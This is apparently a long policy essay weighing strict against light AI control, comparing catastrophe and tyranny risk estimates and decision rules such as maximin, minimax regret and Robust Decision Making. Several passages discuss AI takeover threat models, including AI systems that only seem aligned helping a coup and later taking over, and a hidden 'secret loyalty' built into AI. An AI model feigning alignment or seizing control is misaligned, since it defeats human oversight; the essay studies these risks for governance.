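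In the extreme case, any control at all creates the full 20 per cent risk of entrenched power, and stricter control adds nothing more. Starting small would then carry the full risk but give only part of the protection, so the strictest policy, x = 1, is better than any halfway one. Its total expected loss is 0.015 + 0.20k, compared with 0.30 for no controls. The strictest policy is therefore best if k is below about 1.4, and no control is best if k is higher.

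Halfway policies can also fail because they don't prevent much. If a halt works only when every country with enough chips joins, a halt in half of them might leave P_c almost unchanged, even though those countries would still build the monitoring system. Whether a compromise makes sense depends on the shape of both curves, and nobody has measured either. A single scale of strictness is also a simplification, because equally strict policies can differ in how easy they are to abuse.

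### Three policies in two possible worlds

A rougher method avoids the curves and compares a few policies in a few possible worlds. In a world of dangerous technology, AI makes mass attacks or loss of control likely unless the state acts. In a world of fragile institutions, the technology is easier to manage, but leaders would probably abuse strong powers over it. These invented figures give the percentage chance of catastrophe under each policy in each world.

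| Policy | Dangerous technology | Fragile institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 30 | 5 |
| Targeted | 15 | 12 |
| Strict | 5 | 30 |

Let p be the probability that the technology is the main danger. The expected chance of catastrophe, in per cent, is 5 + 25p for Light, 12 + 3p for Targeted and 30 − 25p for Strict. Light and Targeted are equal when p is 7/22, or about 0.32, and Targeted and Strict are equal when p is 18/28, or about 0.64. Targeted has the lowest expected chance of catastrophe between those values, although it is not the best policy in either world. At p = 0.5, the chance is 13.5 per cent under Targeted and 17.5 per cent under each of the others.

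The range also depends on k. If every catastrophe in the world of fragile institutions were a permanent tyranny, and tyranny counted double, Targeted would be best when p was between about 0.48 and 0.78. The two worlds could also coincide, with both dangerous technology and untrustworthy leaders. In that case, simply adding the columns gives 35 for Light, 27 for Targeted and 35 for Strict.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom, also considers separately what follows if his hypothesis is true and if it is false. If it is false, the case for political liberty and technological progress becomes stronger. The essay also argues that giving power to a global government would probably raise existential risk overall. If that is right, the numbers in the Strict row should be higher.

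The targeted policy looks good partly because of the numbers invented for this example. If it left a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe in the dangerous world instead of 15, Light or Strict would be better at every value of p. A decision-maker who cannot assign a value to p could use a rule such as maximin or minimax regret, which needs no probabilities for the two worlds.

### Where the probabilities come from

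Most published estimates of P_c come from surveys. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and describes its method in its *FAQ*. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI.

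Estimates of P_t are rarer. The economist Bryan Caplan gave one in a 2008 book chapter on totalitarianism, which he quoted in an Econlib blog post the same year. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives another in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan (2025) asked Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, for his own probabilities.

| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
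|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Human extinction or something similar from AI | Varies with the question | Median 5%, or 10% on one wording |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% for the concerned group, 0.12% for the sceptics |
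| Filan | AI takeover | Not given | About 10% |
| Filan | AI-enabled coup in the United States | Not given | About 10% |
| 80,000 Hours | Totalitarian rule that entrenches itself | About a century | 0.3% |
| Econlib | World totalitarian government that lasts at least a thousand years | Starts within a thousand years | 5% |

These numbers describe different events over different periods, so it would be a mistake to put them straight into the formula. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about mass death, which includes attacks that humanity would survive. Caplan's estimate is for a regime that rules the whole world, whereas Davidson was considering one country.

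AI Impacts notes that it asked four versions of the question and got similar answers. Critics were not persuaded, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the questions. Similar answers to four wordings rule out one odd phrase as the explanation, but they don't show that AI researchers are good at predicting human extinction, because researchers have never had a chance to practise such predictions.

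The concerned group's estimate in the 22-person study was more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate. The concerned participants were all specialists in the subject, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the accuracy of superforecasters and specialists in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, using 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups did about equally well, so the available track record gives little reason to prefer either estimate.

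Davidson called his own figures "very made up". He thought several steps towards a coup were fairly likely, including that a few companies would build superintelligent systems and that their chief executives would want more power. He thought it less likely that someone would decide to do something egregious, such as building in a secret loyalty, and that the plan would then work. Giving each of these two steps a 40 per cent chance makes 16 per cent before allowing for the other steps, and he treated 16 as roughly the same as 10. He then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because a company leader and a head of state could each attempt a coup.

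80,000 Hours also multiplied the probabilities of separate steps. It put a 25 per cent chance on technology making permanent rule possible, 25 per cent on someone trying, and 5 per cent on that person succeeding, for a total of about 0.3 per cent, or 1 in 330. Doubling each guess would make the total 2.5 per cent. An earlier version of the article had put the risk at about 1 in 30,000, and Althaus replied that he thought the probability of a totalitarian regime controlling a significant part of humanity's future was considerably higher. In its forum post *Stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours said it had revised the article in response to feedback. The new estimate is roughly a hundred times the earlier one, which shows how little evidence there is to constrain it.

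The 5 per cent estimate for success also depends on people fighting back. 80,000 Hours says the risk is low partly because the rest of the world would resist, so the estimate would be too low under any policy that made resistance harder.

Caplan argued that past totalitarian regimes ended because foreign armies defeated them or because a new leader relaxed the system. He thinks comparison with freer countries encouraged such reforms, as 80,000 Hours explains. A single world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours. His probability therefore rises to 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 per cent if the number does not fall. Together with his overall figure of 5 per cent, this implies that he thought a single world government was at most 20 per cent likely.

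Caplan's conditional estimates are more useful for choosing a policy than his overall one because they show how much the risk would change. If they are right and k is 1, creating a world government to control AI makes sense only if it cuts the chance of the other catastrophe by about 25 percentage points. His estimates are guesses from before modern AI, and they cover a thousand years. But even if they are five times too high, the cut would still have to be about 5 points.

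One similar clue about the slope of P_c comes from Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the first AI systems humans couldn't stop from eliminating humanity would want to do so, given how much companies now spend on safety. If companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encouraged, he would put the chance at 50 per cent. These estimates suggest that safety work matters a great deal, but they don't show how much of it a regulator could bring about.

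The 2026 panel's estimates for slow and rapid progress differ by 8 percentage points. That difference may not equal the benefit of slowing AI down, because the panel compared two possible worlds, and a world in which progress is slow because the research is hard may differ from one in which governments forced it to slow down. The same experts put a roughly 25 per cent chance on at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies turning authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. Many authoritarian governments eventually fall, so this is not an estimate of permanent tyranny. It also leaves out China and Russia, where Davidson thinks the risk of an AI-enabled executive coup is very large.

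### Is permanent tyranny worse than extinction?

The value of k is partly a moral question. If a good long-term future has a value of 1, extinction has a value of 0, and the future under a permanent tyranny has a value of v, then tyranny loses 1 − v and extinction loses 1, so k = 1 − v. A mild dictatorship that left people 90 per cent of what they could have had would make k 0.1. Life under the regime would have to be worse than extinction for k to exceed 1.

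Some people think a future under an oppressive regime could be as bad as extinction. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* explains that such a future might contain vast suffering. 80,000 Hours says that billions of people trapped in a terrible situation with little hope of recovery would be as bad as extinction or worse. It adds that if AI systems can suffer, a regime could mistreat them too, which would greatly increase the number of victims.

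Alexander disagrees. He thinks that even if someone used AI to become a dictator, things would "probably go fine" in most cases. With enough wealth for everyone and no rivals to fear, the dictator would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and most people are not that sadistic. And if humanity spread to other stars, most people would live too far away for the dictator to control.

Historical examples are of only limited help here. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, but its leaders were neither rich nor secure. A better reply to Alexander is that rulers can do terrible things without being sadists. Mao's Great Leap Forward pursued economic growth and caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. A secure ruler with a bad theory would face even less pressure to abandon it. People who seize power also differ from the general population,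 and Filan suggested that anyone who stages a coup is probably more bellicose than average.

Even if Alexander is right about most dictators, k could still be high. Suppose nine out of ten permanent regimes would be a tenth as bad as extinction, and the other would be ten times as bad as extinction. The average k is then 1.09. Someone who thinks the typical dictator would be fairly harmless therefore still has to consider the worst one.

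How long the regime lasts matters less than whether a good future is still possible afterward. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe only if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential. If the chances of a good future are still there when it ends, he calls it a "dark age". A century of tyranny might be a dark age, and its k compared with extinction would then be small for someone who cares mostly about the distant future. The k would be larger for someone who cares mostly about people alive now, because the tyranny would last for the rest of their lives. Davidson similarly says that coups in weaker countries might have little effect on humanity's long-term future but would be awful for the people living there.

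The comparison with extinction can also mislead, because many catastrophes from weak control would not kill everyone. Civilisation would probably recover from an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity. Compared with that, a permanent tyranny could easily have a k above 1, even for someone who would choose it over extinction. Separate weights for a recoverable attack, extinction and tyranny would therefore be better. A single k is reasonable only when the mix of disasters included in P_c stays about the same across policies.

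### How one catastrophe can lead to the other

The two risks share causes, and either catastrophe could bring about the other, but R adds them as if they were unrelated. Rapid AI progress makes both catastrophes more likely, according to the 2026 expert panel. A survivable AI attack could frighten a country into giving its leader emergency powers, and Caplan warned in 2008 that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government that turned totalitarian.

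This adds a benefit to control. Suppose a survivable disaster would raise the chance of entrenched power by 20 percentage points. Then each percentage point of disaster risk that a government removes also lowers tyranny risk by a fifth of a point. In the earlier invented example with k = 1, the best x rises only from about 0.50 to about 0.54.

Alignment connects the risks in a more complicated way. A president who knew that the military's AI systems were misaligned would be foolish to use them for a coup. Davidson accepts that a coup could therefore become more likely if people widely knew that alignment had been solved. But he worries more about systems that only seem aligned, which could help a president stage a coup and later take over themselves. That outcome would count toward both P_c and P_t.

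Adding the two probabilities double-counts cases in which both catastrophes happen. If the chance of an AI takeover is 6.7 per cent and the chance of tyranny is 5 per cent, the chance of at least one is 11.7 per cent only if they never happen together. It would be about 11.4 per cent if they were independent, and 6.7 per cent if every tyranny ended in an AI takeover. Policies can't be compared properly using separate estimates of each risk, because these leave out the connection between them. For example, a single national project that concentrated power and rushed its safety tests would make it more likely that both catastrophes happen.

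### The precautionary principle

Many people would rather not calculate expected losses from such poor estimates. The *precautionary principle* seems to offer an alternative, under which governments should act against serious threats before the science is certain. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply it to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that because the harm would be so great, states have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though experts disagree about the probability.

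But the same reasoning works against regulation. Experts disagree about how likely a global system of chip control is to become a permanent tyranny, and such a tyranny would do enormous harm too. By this reasoning, states would also have a duty not to build the system.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to the precautionary principle in general. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) considers a strong version that makes whoever creates a potential risk prove that it is safe, and requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein rejects this version because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all. An AI company cannot prove that its model will never help a terrorist, a government cannot prove that no future president will abuse its licensing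 office, and a legislature cannot prove that passing no law is safe. The principle seems to give an answer only when people ignore every risk except the one they already had in mind.

Defenders of the precautionary principle can reply that Sunstein criticizes a version that is easy to refute. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* notes a weak version, which is limited to serious or irreversible damage and does not reverse the burden of proof. A careful defender would add that the precaution must be checked for the same kind of damage as the threat. If a chemical might cause irreversible harm and banning it would only cost money, the principle clearly favours a ban. It gives no answer only when the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe, which most precautions could not.

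This is a good reply, and it helps with some AI policies. Requiring companies to report serious incidents, for example, could help prevent a catastrophe and is very unlikely to create a dictator, so governments need not wait for better probability estimates before adopting that rule. But the reply does not settle the choice between strict and weak control, because either could plausibly lead to irreversible harm.

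A defender might break the tie by ignoring any risk below some threshold, such as 1 per cent. That would remove both 80,000 Hours' 0.3 per cent for permanent totalitarianism and the sceptics' 0.12 per cent for an AI catastrophe. It would keep the concerned experts' 20 per cent, along with Caplan's 25 per cent for tyranny under a single world government. A government would therefore have to decide whose estimates to believe before it could apply the threshold.

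## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

People face *deep uncertainty* when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model of how actions lead to results. AI policy fits this description. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that neither engineers nor officials can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do. They mention FrontierMath, a set of problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to resist AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2 per cent of the problems, and then OpenAI's o3 solved over 25 per cent. It is probably even harder to predict what a future president would do with a licensing office for AI.

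Governments usually rank dangers by their best guesses anyway, and prepare for those at the top. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was Covid-19, and the preparations had not allowed for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for choosing without a best guess.

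### Three rules that need no probabilities

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) traces it to 1950 work by the statistician Abraham Wald. In the previous section's invented example, Light controls carried a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe if the technology was dangerous and 5 per cent if institutions were fragile. The figures were 15 and 12 per cent for Targeted controls, and 5 and 30 per cent for Strict controls. The worst case is therefore 30 per cent for Light and Strict but 15 per cent for Targeted, so maximin favours Targeted.

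*Minimax regret*, an alternative from the statistician Leonard Savage, compares each policy with the best one available in the same world. If L(c, s) is the chance of catastrophe under policy c in world s, the *regret* of c in s is:

L(c, s) − min L(d, s), where d ranges over all the available policies

Under minimax regret, the decision-maker chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The lowest available chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent in both worlds, so Light has regrets of 25 and 0 percentage points, Targeted 10 and 7, and Strict 0 and 25. The decision-maker therefore chooses Targeted under this rule too, since its largest regret is 10. Environmental researchers often use minimax regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), for example, applies it to plans for cutting carbon dioxide when nobody knows which model structure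 is right.

*Robust satisficing* means setting a limit on what is acceptable and choosing the policy that stays within it across the widest range of futures. If the limit is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, Targeted is acceptable in both worlds and the other policies in only one each. If the limit is 10 per cent, Targeted is acceptable in neither world and becomes the worst of the three. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) found no guidance in the literature on how to set the limit, and presume that decision-makers choose their own.

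### When the rules disagree

Maximin and minimax regret agree in that example partly because its numbers are so symmetrical. In this second invented table, the technology is instead so dangerous that no policy helps very much. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Policy | Dangerous technology | Fragile institutions | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
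| Targeted | 45 | 20 | 45 | 15 |
| Strict | 40 | 35 | 40 | 30 |

Maximin now favours Strict, while minimax regret favours Targeted. Every policy does worst in the dangerous world, so maximin compares the policies only there. Strict is 5 points better than Targeted in that world, and the 15 points of risk that Strict adds in the other world do not affect the maximin choice. Minimax regret counts both differences, but not the 40 per cent chance of catastrophe that no policy can remove in the dangerous world. The economist Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which give the same answer only in special cases.

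Strict has the lowest expected loss only when p, again the probability that the technology is the main danger, is above 0.75. A government that chose Strict by maximin because it distrusted probabilities would therefore be acting as if it were at least 75 per cent sure that the technology was the main danger. Maximin makes more sense when avoiding the worst case costs only money. Here, avoiding it raises the chance of a different catastrophe, so minimax regret seems the better rule.

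### When a compromise is the worst choice

Both rules can also favour a bad compromise. In the third table, Targeted scores 28 in both worlds and the other policies keep their original scores.

| Policy | Dangerous technology | Fragile institutions | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30 | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Targeted | 28 | 28 | 28 | 23 |
| Strict | 5 | 30 | 30 | 25 |

Targeted is now the kind of halfway policy described earlier, strong enough for a leader to abuse but too weak to stop misuse. For example, officials might have the power to shut down any domestic data centre, but attackers could still download an open model from abroad. Targeted still ranks first under both maximin and minimax regret, by two points, but no value of p gives it the lowest expected chance of catastrophe.

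Tossing a coin between Light and Strict would give a 17.5 per cent chance of catastrophe in both worlds, much lower than 28 per cent. No legislature should make AI policy this way, but the coin toss is a good test of a compromise. The original Targeted policy passes because its chances of catastrophe, 15 and 12 per cent, are both below 17.5.

One way to avoid the bad compromise is to minimise the average regret instead of the largest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* also considers this alternative. Targeted has an average regret of 23, compared with 12.5 for each of the others. But a plain average gives the two worlds equal weight, so it always leads to the same choice as minimising expected loss with p = 0.5.

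Splitting the choice is sometimes better than either a compromise or a coin toss. Manski considers a health service choosing between treatments A and B without knowing which is better. If it can treat patients differently, the minimax-regret choice is to give some patients A and the rest B. The share that gets B is the most the service could lose by giving everyone A, divided by the sum of that loss and the most it could lose by giving everyone B. With a possible loss of 25 from Light and 25 from Strict, half the world's countries would adopt Light and half Strict. Such a split might work against entrenched power, because a tyranny in one country would leave others free, at least at first. It would work badly against misuse, because an engineered virus released in a lightly regulated country would spread to the strict ones.

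### Robust Decision Making

Real policymakers have to plan for far more than two possible worlds. Around 2000, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) to test policies against many possible futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe the method in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. First, the participants agree on their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then run each candidate policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and use statistical software to find the conditions that the failures have in common. The participants use these results to compare policies or design better ones, and test the new ones in the same way until they settle on a policy.

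RAND calls this running the analysis backward. The participants start with a policy and ask what would have to be true for them to reject it, instead of predicting the future and then choosing a policy. In the original three-policy example, someone should reject Targeted in favor of Light only if they think p is below about 0.32. Two people who disagree about p may both put it well above that number, in which case their disagreement doesn't affect the choice between the two policies.

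The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, used the method to test its 2005 plan, which ignored climate change. The agency planned to increase groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycled water use by 600 per cent. RAND simulated 200 futures up to 2030. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

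The failures occurred only when three of the model's six uncertain factors combined: rainfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, the amount soaking into underground reserves dropped by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency could cut the failures to about 30 by checking the gap between supply and demand every five years and acting if it grew too large. It chose to do this and also to expand recycling and the storage of water from wet years, which left 25 failures. More measures would have removed almost all of them but been harder to carry out. According to Lempert and colleagues, the plan won support even from customers who doubted climate change.

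Much of the benefit came from how the agency set up the problem. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that such methods mainly help people frame a decision, whereas decision theory usually starts after someone has listed the options and the possible worlds. In one of Helgeson's examples, researchers studying Boston's reservoirs started with the goal of a 95 per cent chance of meeting demand in any year, then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would cause the existing system to miss it. Climate scientists then needed to estimate only the chance that Boston would be too dry, rather than forecast the whole climate. But "too dry" includes everything from a slight shortage to a severe drought, and an AI study that counted only "catastrophes" would also group together outcomes of very different severity.

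### What a model of AI policy would need

*Rebooting AI Governance* (2023), a proposal on the forum LessWrong, recommends using these methods for AI and sorting the inputs into uncertainties, policy levers, relationships and metrics. For a choice between weak and strong control, these inputs might look like this.

| Input | Water plan | AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainties | Rainfall, cost of imported water | How soon open models catch up, how many people would attempt a mass attack, how willing leaders are to abuse their powers |
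| Policy levers | Recycling, storage | Licensing, chip monitoring, limits on open weights, court review |
| Relationships | How rainfall and demand lead to shortages | How each control changes the chances of misuse, loss of control and a coup |
| Metrics | Total cost | Chance of each kind of catastrophe, delay to new medicines |

The relationships would be the hardest part, because nobody has measured how much a chip register raises the chance of a coup. Engineers, by contrast, can check a model of a reservoir against decades of records. *Rebooting AI Governance* suggests an agent-based model, in which simulated governments, companies and users each follow their own rules and affect one another. But someone still has to write those rules, and running the model more times will not correct any that are wrong. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*,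 recommends using several models, which would at least show whether a policy looks good only under one set of rules.

RAND has already dealt with one of these difficulties, the behaviour of future politicians. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress guaranteed insurers against very large terrorism losses. When it was considering whether to renew the guarantee in 2007, a central question was whether the programme saved taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the two most important were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay nothing and concluded that the programme would be costly, but it saved money at almost any other level of payment.

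Analysts modelling AI policy could treat future leaders in the same way. They could vary the chance that officials will abuse a licensing law from 0 to 100 per cent, instead of assuming that officials will use it as intended, and find the point at which the law would do more harm than good. This would show how much people need to trust future governments before supporting the law, though not how likely abuse is. The question of how much trust is needed is much easier to argue about.

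### What researchers have tried

No one seems to have done a full RDM study of AI policy. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance. More modestly, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that US officials use forecasts to build scenarios instead of choosing the best policy for one predicted date.

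RAND has also run role-playing exercises about AI crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, in which players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. Each two-hour session had 10 to 16 players. They first had to respond to a huge cyberattack from an unknown source, and then learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so the ability to trace an attack quickly would be useful in all of these cases. But the exercise explored only one scenario in detail, so it could not show how a policy would do across hundreds of scenarios.

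The pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues comes closest to RDM. It has 28 scenarios of four kinds: loss of control, concentrated power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. The team listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as containing an AI system already in use, and rated 13 of them against the scenarios. They judged each capability's relevance, effectiveness and side effects, and whether a government could improvise it in time or use something else instead. They then compared five ways of setting priorities. One was to favour any capability that was useful and did not backfire badly, and another was to consider only the most severe scenarios.

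Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except one, which counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems in use met it in 32 per cent, the highest share. Because so few capabilities were rated, and none by more than two raters, the team puts little weight on the exact order. If the broad pattern held in a larger study, governments could start improving coordination before they agreed on how likely each danger was.

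The result for containment is less reassuring for people who fear concentrated power. An office that can cut off any AI system in the country during an emergency could also cut off an opposition party's systems before an election. The pilot rated side effects, and one of its rules excluded capabilities that endanger third parties, but it assumed a generally competent government trying to end the crisis. In a coup by the head of state, the government would be causing the crisis, and its ability to contain AI would help the plotters.

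### Hidden probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad raise two challenges to robust satisficing. One is that the rule may depend on the probabilities it is supposed to do without. It favours the policy that is acceptable in more futures than its rivals, but there is no natural unit for counting futures. Someone has to decide how much weight each future gets, and weights that add up to 1 look just like probabilities.

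A decision-maker could try to avoid this by comparing policies across probabilities instead of futures. In the original three-policy example, Light keeps the expected chance of catastrophe at or below 15 per cent when p is at most 0.4, and Strict does so when p is at least 0.6. Targeted does so for every value of p, so it is acceptable over the widest range. But this comparison treats all values of p as equally important. If that means they are equally likely to be correct, an objection from Savage applies. The values average 0.5, so the decision-maker has a probability after all and could use it to minimise expected loss.

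The philosophers reply that when the evidence is poor, perhaps no exact probability is correct, and a reasonable person's opinion should be as vague as the evidence. The values of p may then not be competing guesses at a true probability. In that case, measuring the range is like counting votes on a committee, which shows how much support a proposal has but not how likely each member is to be right.

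They are not sure how many people this will persuade. Writers on RDM often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct probabilities exist. The reply also fails for most RDM studies, because they count futures and exactly one future will happen. Maximin and minimax regret avoid this problem because they do not count futures, but as a result a single extreme future can determine the choice.

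The challenge therefore seems right about how people normally use RDM, but it is less serious than it might appear, because analysts can vary the weights and see whether the answer changes. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a climate study by Robalino and Lempert that did something similar. It compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for new technology, using 1,611 combinations of assumptions. It then mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from textbook assumptions. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or large, so people could use this result without agreeing on exact probabilities.

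### Why settle for good enough?

The other challenge for robust satisficing is to explain why anyone should choose the policy that is acceptable in the most futures over the one that is best in the most futures. Satisficing, as the economist Herbert Simon conceived it, saves effort because people consider options one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough. Saving effort doesn't justify robust satisficing, because officials using it compare several policies side by side.

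In 1966 M. K. Starr proposed choosing the policy that is best over the widest range of probabilities. In the original example, Light is best over about 32 per cent of the range of p, Targeted over slightly more and Strict over 36 per cent, so Starr's rule selects Strict. Now suppose officials draft a second strict policy, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe in the dangerous world and 26 per cent in the fragile one. The two strict policies are then best over about a fifth of the range each, and Targeted's share falls to 29 per cent. Adding a strict policy has therefore changed the rule's choice from Strict to Light, whose share is still 32 per cent.

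Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which two similar candidates split the vote. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. With a limit of 15 per cent, Targeted remains acceptable for every value of p, no matter how many strict policies the officials add. This advantage is important in policymaking because officials can divide almost any proposal into several versions.

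But the argument supports only a fixed limit, and RDM studies usually measure success by regret, which depends on the other policies being compared. Suppose someone adds a harshly enforced global halt to the second table, with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in the dangerous world and 90 per cent in the fragile one. Few people would choose it, but it reduces the lowest available chance of catastrophe in the dangerous world from 40 per cent to 5. The largest regrets become 55 percentage points for Light, 40 for Targeted and 35 for Strict, so minimax regret switches from Targeted to Strict.

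Lempert and colleagues have defended the use of regret because decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters much more that adding an option should not change which of the others is chosen. They add that a catastrophe is terrible even if nobody could have prevented it. In the second table, Strict has no regret in the dangerous world, although the chance of catastrophe there is 40 per cent.

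Under a fixed limit of 15 per cent, none of the policies in that table is acceptable in the dangerous world, which is a good reason to look for new ones. But the limit gives little help to an official who has looked and found nothing better. It therefore seems sensible to use a fixed limit to decide whether to keep searching, and to use regret to choose among the serious options when time runs out. Mogensen and Thorstad also admit that their voting argument is incomplete, because even if approval voting is better than counting first choices, some other method that needs no limit might be better still.

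A more practical defence would be that these methods lead to good decisions. There is little evidence of this for long-term policy, because most of the results have not happened yet. Thorstad has since argued in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* that methods for deep uncertainty are best understood as rules of thumb that institutions can use for many kinds of problem. The water plan provides some support for this view, but there is no comparable case for AI.

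### Which futures to include

All of these rules depend on which futures the analyst lists. Suppose an analyst divides the dangerous world into three, one with an engineered pandemic, one with a cyberattack and one with an escaped AI system, and leaves the fragile world as it is. If the policies keep their original scores and the limit is 10 per cent, Strict is acceptable in three of the four worlds, Light in one and Targeted in none. Strict was tied with Light and is now clearly ahead, although the dangers have not changed. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method and give an example from American emergency planning. Planners used 15 national scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and this biased the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist attacks.

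Such repetition does not affect maximin, but adding a single new world can change which policy it selects. Suppose we add to the original table a world in which a hostile country ignores the controls and takes the lead in AI, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent under Light, 45 per cent under Targeted and 50 per cent under Strict. Light then becomes the maximin choice. Minimax regret still selects Targeted, because the policies differ by at most 10 percentage points in the new world.

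Leaving a world out can matter just as much. Druzin and colleagues justify AI regulation partly by Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which he proposed for dangers that nobody can assign probabilities to. The worst case they consider is AI development going catastrophically wrong. If that were the only world in the original table, maximin and minimax regret would favour Strict instead of Targeted.

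Some futures are missing from the analysis because nobody has thought of them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that this is a particular problem with the most advanced AI, since many of its possible harms have no precedent. Simulating thousands of futures helps only a little, because the computer only combines factors that people have given it. RDM analysts also search for cases that would overturn their conclusions and ask participants to suggest new futures. These steps reduce the problem, but analysts cannot know how much is still missing.

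Making the known biases visible is easier. For concentrated power, Mengesha and colleagues decided in advance to vary three things: whether someone intends the outcome, whether they have legal authority and whether the AI acts without human approval. They then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. Critics can see what the team chose to vary and propose something else. But three of the pilot's four kinds of crisis are dangers of weak control, so a simple count across all 28 scenarios would favour capabilities that deal with those. Giving the dangers of weak and strong control equal numbers of scenarios would be much the same as setting p at 0.5, although it would look fairer.

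## Waiting, irreversibility and the value of keeping options

Expected loss, maximin and minimax regret all treat AI policy as a single choice. In practice a government can start with one policy, learn more and then switch, so it also matters which policies it could abandon later. *Option value* is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Politicians who want better evidence before they regulate AI are appealing to option value, and so are people who want to pause AI development until researchers understand the dangers.

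### The premium on reversible choices

The idea comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to open a virgin redwood forest to clear-cut logging. Loggers who spare the forest this year can still cut it down next year, but they can't undo the cutting. As Sunstein explains in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), Arrow and Fisher argued that if the costs and benefits are uncertain and better information is coming, the owners should give up some profit to wait for it. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, also published in 1974, Henry studied plans for a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

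OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that could be cleared for farmland. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the farm would earn 50 now and 50 later. The forest is worth 20 now and will later be worth either 130 or 10, with equal probability. Keeping it for good is worth 20 + 70 = 90 on average, so an owner who had to decide once and for all would clear it and get 100. An owner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and farm the land if it doesn't, which is worth 20 + (130 + 50)/2 = 110 on average. The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the gain from waiting over the best immediate commitment, which is 10 here. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, uses the term for the value of learning once the owner has kept the forest, which is 110 − 90 = 20.

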